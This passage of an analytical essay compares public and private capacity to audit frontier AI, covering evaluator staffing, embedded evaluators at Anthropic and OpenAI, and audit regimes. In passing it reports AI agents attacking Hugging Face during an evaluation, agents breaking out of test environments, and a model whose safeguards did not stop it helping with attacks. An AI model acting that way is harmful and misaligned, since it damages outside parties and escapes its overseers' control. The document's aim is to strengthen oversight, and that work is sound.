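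CAISI combined the results with a method borrowed from school exams. It assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

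The formula gives each model one number for ability, so it can hide the pattern that UK AISI and Irregular found in GLM-5.2, which is good at short tasks and bad at long ones. CAISI also used the formula to estimate DeepSeek's score on the full set of hacking puzzles from a sample, and labelled the score as an estimate. UK AISI, which tested only cyber skills, put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short tasks. This doesn't conflict with CAISI's broader estimate, which also covers mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning.

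The two institutes later jointly evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders may no longer be able to judge its technical depth from such evaluations.

### Tests that the best models outgrow

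Public and private evaluators have both had trouble building tests hard enough for the strongest American models. UK AISI found in April 2026 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had measured. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of UK AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end. Once models finish a simulation, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which is better, and UK AISI's specialists have to build a harder one.

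METR measured Mythos Preview by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers higher values unreliable with its current tasks. METR has also disclosed other weaknesses. In March it corrected the horizons of some recent models, lowering them by up to 20 per cent, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists research notes on how far the results depend on modelling assumptions.

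UK AISI measures how far a model gets in a particular kind of attack, which matters to people who defend networks, while METR measures how quickly agents are improving at long tasks in general. Both kinds of measurement require people who can invent tests and notice when those tests stop working. On this evidence, both organizations have such people, and it is hard to say which has the better ones.

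### METR's six days at OpenAI

Private auditors have published more than public evaluators about how AI agents misbehave inside the companies that develop them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

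Three people did the investigation, two from METR and one from another non-profit. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. He also admitted that the field lacks good ways of understanding what many agents are doing together.

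These investigators knew how their evidence could mislead them and said so, which is a good sign of technical depth. More time and more people would have helped, but nobody has yet invented the method they needed. A public evaluator with the same six days would probably have faced the same problem.

UK AISI's team on hidden reasoning studies related questions, so the difference in published work may be due more to whom OpenAI invited than to who was able to investigate.

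Evaluators in both sectors have also caused harm. In 2026, evaluations run with private partners led to unintended actions on live systems, and so did one that UK AISI ran itself. The break-ins by Anthropic's agents also began in test environments that should have been sealed. These cases can't show which sector is more careful without a count of the risky evaluations each has run, and organisations that report their accidents will look worse than those that don't. But the cases are evidence that private expertise isn't enough to keep a test contained.

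### Private auditors compete for the same people

METR pays much more than UK AISI but still struggles to compete with the developers for staff. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers. She called growing the team the central constraint on its research and said fundraising limited recruitment because of "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. The problem may have eased since her post, which predates METR's current rules on donations. In its June 2026 report, METR credited strong interest from candidates and generous donors for a round of hiring that included researchers from leading doctoral programmes.

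Even so, METR has only 25 technical staff, six of whom are inside Anthropic. If it placed six people in each of four developers, one person would be left for everything else.

A developer can also try to buy an auditor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A developer could not buy UK AISI, though it can still hire individual staff from it.

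Ordinary consulting firms, a possible source of technical staff, employ about 1,121 skilled machine-learning researchers, according to an estimate by Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) in *How much technical talent is there?* The 80 per cent confidence interval is 252 to 3,165. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered relevant services and employed about 3.27 million people. Based on LinkedIn CVs, they estimated that about one in every 2,900 of these employees was a skilled machine-learning researcher.

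The estimate is even less certain than that interval suggests. The method correctly rejected 92.6 per cent of unqualified people in a test set of 585 CVs. At that rate, it would wrongly accept more than 240,000 unqualified people among 3.27 million. The researchers' statistical model corrects for such errors, but the result then depends heavily on how rare they assume the talent to be. When they applied the method to Anthropic, where they lacked the more detailed CV assessments, it gave a figure of nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 staff. They call this implausibly low and attribute it to assumptions that suit consultancies.

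They also tested eight firms directly in a three-day trial in the summer of 2025, after approaching 97 organisations and receiving 20 applications. The firms had to program a method for making a model forget what it has learned and add it to existing test software. Three firms scored above 90 per cent, and two more earned a conditional recommendation. The success rate is weak evidence about consultancies in general, because firms that apply for such a trial are probably better than average and more than half of those approached were not among the 403 consultancies. Two AI models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, failed all 16 runs, but agents have improved so much since then that this result is out of date.

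The trial showed that some consultants can do technically demanding work, but even the best firms wanted an outside expert to set the goals and direct the research. A consultancy could therefore supply people to run evaluations for an auditor or a government that already knew what to test. The firms charged between $45 and $350 an hour, or roughly $81,000 to $630,000 for a year of 1,800 hours. A government whose rules prevent it from paying an employee $400,000 may be able to pay a contractor that much for the same work, which makes premise 2 less of an obstacle to getting the tests done.

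Nobody seems to have counted the people who could carry out the independent audits that new laws require. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the documentary *The AI Doc* that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety. UK AISI's technical staff alone would make up half of that, and Schons and colleagues note that a single training programme has supported several hundred researchers since 2021. The number of people working on AI safety is surely higher than 200, but it includes many researchers who have never audited a company.

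### Auditors inside the companies

Developers can limit what private auditors see, or drop them, however skilled the auditors are. To address this objection, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "employee-like access".

Apollo Research had been arguing for embedding evaluators with AI developers. Evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), those tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while the developer is still using it internally, and the danger depends partly on the developer's own monitoring and procedures, which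 an outsider with only the finished model can't examine. Public evaluators face the same problem, since CAISI and UK AISI do much of their testing on models that are nearly ready for release.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI. Since October, six METR staff have had company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may discuss almost anything with them except customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs the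 company's approval before it publishes.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The comparison is also legally weak, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

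OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to and can withhold information on grounds such as security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal messages.

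OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

Apollo won some protection against a developer that wants to bury bad news. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Readers of Apollo's two planned reports should therefore be able to see where OpenAI held something back, even if they don't learn what it was.

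All the embedded evaluators that the two companies have named so far are private. Developers may be more willing to admit an organisation that can't fine them or pass what it learns to other parts of government. If so, private auditors will see more of how frontier models are developed than public evaluators do, and will gain technical depth from that access, whatever salaries governments offer.

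Among the public bodies, only the EU AI Office could see such material without the developer's permission. It could require OpenAI to hand over training records like those Apollo's team will study, but it would need people as skilled as Apollo's to understand them.

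## Whether clearances and permanence make up for less technical depth

The sceptic's fifth premise is that the advantages of public staff, mainly security clearances and permanence, don't make up for missing skill. A defender of public supervision can argue that they do:

1. Public staff see things that private auditors can't.
2. They stay, and remember what they have seen.
3. What they see and remember makes their supervision better.
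4. The improvement is at least as large as the loss from having less technical depth.

The loss of technical depth varies by agency and task. UK AISI and CAISI matched a specialist company on an ordinary cyber evaluation, so the argument that clearances and permanence make up for less depth matters most for the AI Office and for the hardest work, such as finding abilities that a model conceals.

### What public staff see and remember

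The six METR staff inside Anthropic probably see more of how the company controls its models than anyone at CAISI does. A clearance gives access to classified government information, but not to a developer's internal information. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an argument by Ziosi and others that, for tests requiring both deep access and clearances, government institutes may be limited to models from their own jurisdiction. If that limit were strict, British evaluators would have few frontier models to examine, although American developers have given UK AISI early access to theirs.

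Defenders of government supervisors can point to two advantages over private auditors. A private auditor sees intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers only if a government shares it, and no developer can cancel the AI Office's legal right to documents. But none of UK AISI, CAISI and the AI Office is guaranteed access to both government intelligence and developers' confidential information. UK AISI and CAISI work closely with intelligence agencies but depend on developers' goodwill. The AI Office has legal powers over developers, but Europe's intelligence services belong to the member states.

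Public staff don't reliably stay either, as UK AISI's short terms and CAISI's changes of director show. A stronger argument for permanence is that the institution keeps knowledge in its records and test code even when staff leave.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens without a permanent institution. It studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI systems, all of which ran on grants, free computing credits or other support that ended with the project. None documented a permanent team with its own computing power and a mandate lasting several years, so none could easily have repeated its tests on the next generation of models. Private auditors such as METR are more secure, but METR can follow Anthropic from the inside only as long as Anthropic lets it. A public body can keep checking a company that objects, as long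 as its government continues to fund it.

An official with last year's reports can notice that a developer has dropped a test, even if the official couldn't run the test. Comparing last year's score with this year's is harder, because someone has to know whether the test set-up changed. The savings-bank episode, in which borrowed examiners stopped the extra risk-taking, also suggests that general skill matters more than personal memory.

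### When access can replace skill

Nobody has measured whether the gains from clearances and permanence are as large as the loss from less technical depth. The answer depends on how skill and access combine.

Suppose a developer's safety work contains 100 faults. A public team can see 90 per cent of the developer's records and has the skill to recognise 30 per cent of technical faults. A private team can see 50 per cent of the records and has the skill to recognise 60 per cent of technical faults.

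In a first hypothetical case, half the faults are broken promises, which anyone with the right record can spot, and half are badly designed tests in a published report, which anyone with the skill can spot. The public team finds 45 broken promises and 15 bad tests, for a total of 60, and the private team finds 25 and 30, for a total of 55. Access helps with one kind of fault and skill with the other, and the public team's better access more than makes up for its weaker skill.

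If all 100 faults are technical and appear only in unpublished logs, a team has to both obtain a log and understand it to find a fault.

| | Public team | Private team |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found if access and skill add up | 60 | 55 |
| Most faults it could find if each fault needs both | 30 | 50 |
| Likely number if each fault needs both | 27 | 30 |

The last row multiplies the two percentages, which assumes that the logs a team can see are as easy to understand as the others. In the first case, giving the public team every record would raise its likely total from 60 to 65. In the second case, it would raise the total only from 27 to 30, while hiring people who could recognise half the technical faults would raise it to 45.

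A private auditor can also fail to meet a minimum requirement. Without a clearance, even a very skilled team may be unable to judge a model's advice on nuclear weapons.

Adan and colleagues take the minimum-requirement view of independent evaluation. They argue that evaluators need freedom to judge and publish, the capability to run and repeat tests, and continuity over time, and that these are "not interchangeable". In their African cases, teams that controlled an evaluation's design were never more than partially independent unless they also controlled the computing, data and funding they relied on. The only two projects rated highly independent controlled both the design and these resources. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run tests as part of independence. The study also rates independence, not the number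 of faults an evaluator finds, so it supports the minimum-requirement view without settling it.

Premise 5 is therefore true of some tasks and false of others.

### Who is better placed for five tasks

| Task | How access and skill combine | Better placed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a company's risk governance | They mostly add up | A public body with legal powers; otherwise an invited private auditor |
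| Black-box testing | Both sides have the same access, so skill decides | Private auditors, narrowly |
| White-box testing | It needs both | Private auditors, for now |
| Tests that need classified knowledge | They need both | Public bodies |
| Checking a private auditor's report | They partly add up | Public bodies, if some staff have run evaluations |

Many faults in risk governance are gaps between what a company promised and what it did, and an official with the records can find them without having trained a model. The AI Office is best placed to do this because it can demand the records. In Britain and the United States, a private auditor invited by the developer will usually see more than an official.

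The work also needs few staff. Stein and colleagues asked experts how many people it takes to review a company's quality and risk management. The experts' estimates for collecting the evidence, judging it and organising the review add up to 5 to 38 person-weeks per model. Reviewing ten models a year would occupy between one and eight people.

In black-box testing, all evaluators see the same inputs and outputs, so clearances add nothing unless the subject is secret. The tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that public and private evaluators are about equally good at this. Private auditors should probably do the routine testing, because that leaves government evaluators more time for work that only governments can do. Public bodies still have a reason to do some of it, since CAISI and UK AISI published much more of their method than the private company did.

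White-box testing requires access to a model's internals and the skill to learn something from them. Goodfire already does related work at OpenAI. UK AISI probably has people who could do similar work, but it has no right to a model's weights. The AI Office can order an evaluation but has few people who could carry it out. Longer-serving or better-cleared staff would help neither body.

Public bodies have a clear advantage where supervision depends on classified knowledge, because they hold that information and CAISI can already test some models in classified environments. But the team still needs a few people who understand both the classified information and the testing.

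A second private auditor could check the first, but the two might be too close. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that qualified evaluators are few and overlap heavily with the staff of frontier developers and the evaluators those companies hire. They cite other researchers' warning of an intellectual "monoculture". They add that a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A public body doesn't need the company's repeat business, though some of its staff may want jobs there.

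Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body re-examine a random sample of audits, the audits with the most serious consequences, and those that attract credible complaints. The body would accept each audit, accept it with corrections, or find it deficient. Auditors with serious or repeated failures would get no new work.

They also say the oversight body should never conduct evaluations itself, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would be a mistake if, as Collins and Evans suggest, expertise decays without practice. The body could rerun parts of the auditors' tests to keep its skills without competing with them.

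### Stein and colleagues' three steps

Stein and colleagues reached a different allocation by studying who does the auditing in other industries. They suggest that a government decide in three steps:

1. **Criticality.** Ask how severe and uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. If the answers are high, the auditor must be independent of the company, which means a public body or outsiders whom a public body appoints.
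2. **Efficiency.** Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them. A large number of audits that involve no sensitive information favours private auditors.
3. **Suitable auditor.** Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the first two answers.

For advanced AI, they conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in white-box and similarly intrusive tests for critical risks, such as those to national security. Private auditors under public oversight could review governance and most aspects of security, and run the standard black-box tests.

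How critical AI is depends heavily on assumptions. Stein and colleagues' average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 3, were 2.66 for cybersecurity at nuclear plants, 2.43 for aviation and 1.43 for company accounts. Advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could belong near accounting, where private firms do almost all the work, or above nuclear power. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are a reason to put it in the upper part of that range.

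Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe who audits in each industry but do not measure how well the audits work. Public inspectors do much of the work in nuclear security, but that doesn't show that private auditors would do it worse.

The staffing record only partly supports their suggestion that public bodies build the necessary competence when the public cares about a risk. Britain fits this well, but the United States doesn't. Americans do seem to care. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if these slowed development. Yet CAISI's budget did not grow.

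Stein and colleagues would also have governments run the white-box tests for hidden abilities, which governments find hardest to staff. They would leave governance reviews to private auditors, though those reviews take a few people with skills that governments already recruit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that private auditors should do most of the auditing because most governments have the same difficulty building and keeping the expertise at scale. Public authorities would set the rules and enforce them when necessary. The paper warns that without that oversight, audits could turn into "compliance theater". This division of work fits CAISI and the AI Office better than Stein and colleagues' does, but it fits UK AISI worse.

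The two positions overlap, because Stein and colleagues also accept outsiders whom a public body appoints. A government could choose Apollo Research or METR to run a white-box test, pay for it and receive the full results. The auditor would supply the technical depth, and the developer would no longer choose who examines it. But the government would still have to judge whether the auditor had done the work well.

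### The smallest public staff for a mixed arrangement

A public body depends on its contractors if it can't reject their results and explain why. To be able to do both, it needs some people who can judge a report and others who can rerun part of the testing. Stein and colleagues' figures imply that judging reports on ten models a year would take 3 to 17 people. Rerunning a tenth of the tests would take another 3 to 33, for a total of 6 to 50.

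Having a staff at the low end of that range cover every subject would be risky. Suppose a body covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and hidden abilities. It needs two evaluators for each so that one resignation doesn't leave a gap, which makes eight people who can run tests. Adding three people to judge reports brings the smallest safe staff to about 11. The share of tests to rerun and the number of subjects are assumptions, and a government with more ambitious plans would need more people.

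#### The EU's contracts

The AI Office already buys evaluations from outside. Its safety unit probably has enough people to judge the resulting reports, but may not have two evaluators for each subject.

In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, the office did at least run tests that other institutes had designed, Adan and colleagues found. This experience is close to what checking a contractor requires, but it is less useful for writing the contract, which involves deciding what the contractor should test.

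Gardhouse and colleagues report that the independent experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice questioned whether the EU has the resources to enforce its rules. Hiring contractors eases that shortage only if the office keeps enough of its own evaluators free to check their work.

#### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 sets out four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026): the company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's board oversees the whole system. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

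None of the four layers is a public body. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the companies hire their own evaluators.

Scott Kupor heads the federal personnel agency and is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials President Trump chose to coordinate AI policy. He gave a partial answer in October. In an interview that MeriTalk reported, he suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He said the government was "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work.

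To verify in Kupor's sense, the government would need about the same minimum of 11 people, and probably more. Six companies could hire six auditors with different methods, so officials couldn't learn one method and apply it to every report. CAISI's budget would pay for that many evaluators, but they would have little time for its other work.

Access is the harder problem. If the auditors report to the boards, the government has no right to see their reports or the logs behind them, and without these even eleven excellent evaluators could verify nothing.

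#### Tests that a government designs and a company runs

In February 2025 the institute that became CAISI agreed to develop tests jointly with Scale AI. Developers could have Scale run the tests and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argued that the government would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities of its own. Scale was promoting its own service, but the saving is real because the same people can design a test once for many models.

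Under this arrangement, a government needs at least two people in each subject the agreement covers who can both design and run tests. In theory a few test designers would be enough, but unless they run the tests on some models themselves, they won't notice when Scale's set-up makes a model look weaker than it is. Under the agreement, as under the accord, a developer can keep a bad result to itself.

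#### Licensed auditors

Some American states have begun to regulate the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets the state approve organisations as independent verifiers, though it doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by auditors the Commerce Department licenses.

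A body that licenses auditors has to decide whether an applicant knows how to test a model. Kalkar and colleagues suggest examining evaluators with practice cases, hidden among their ordinary work where possible so they don't know which cases are tests. A small group of experienced evaluators could write these cases for the whole country. If each state tried to hire its own group, the states would compete with CAISI and one another for already scarce evaluators.

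Kalkar and colleagues also suggest that the oversight body could sit outside government, where salary caps and political changes would affect it less. One of their models is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies. The law requires those companies to fund it. A similar board for AI could pay its inspectors more than CAISI can, at no cost to taxpayers, which would weaken the sceptic's premise about pay. Its staff would still need a government sponsor to get clearances, so the government would have to keep its own evaluators for classified tests.
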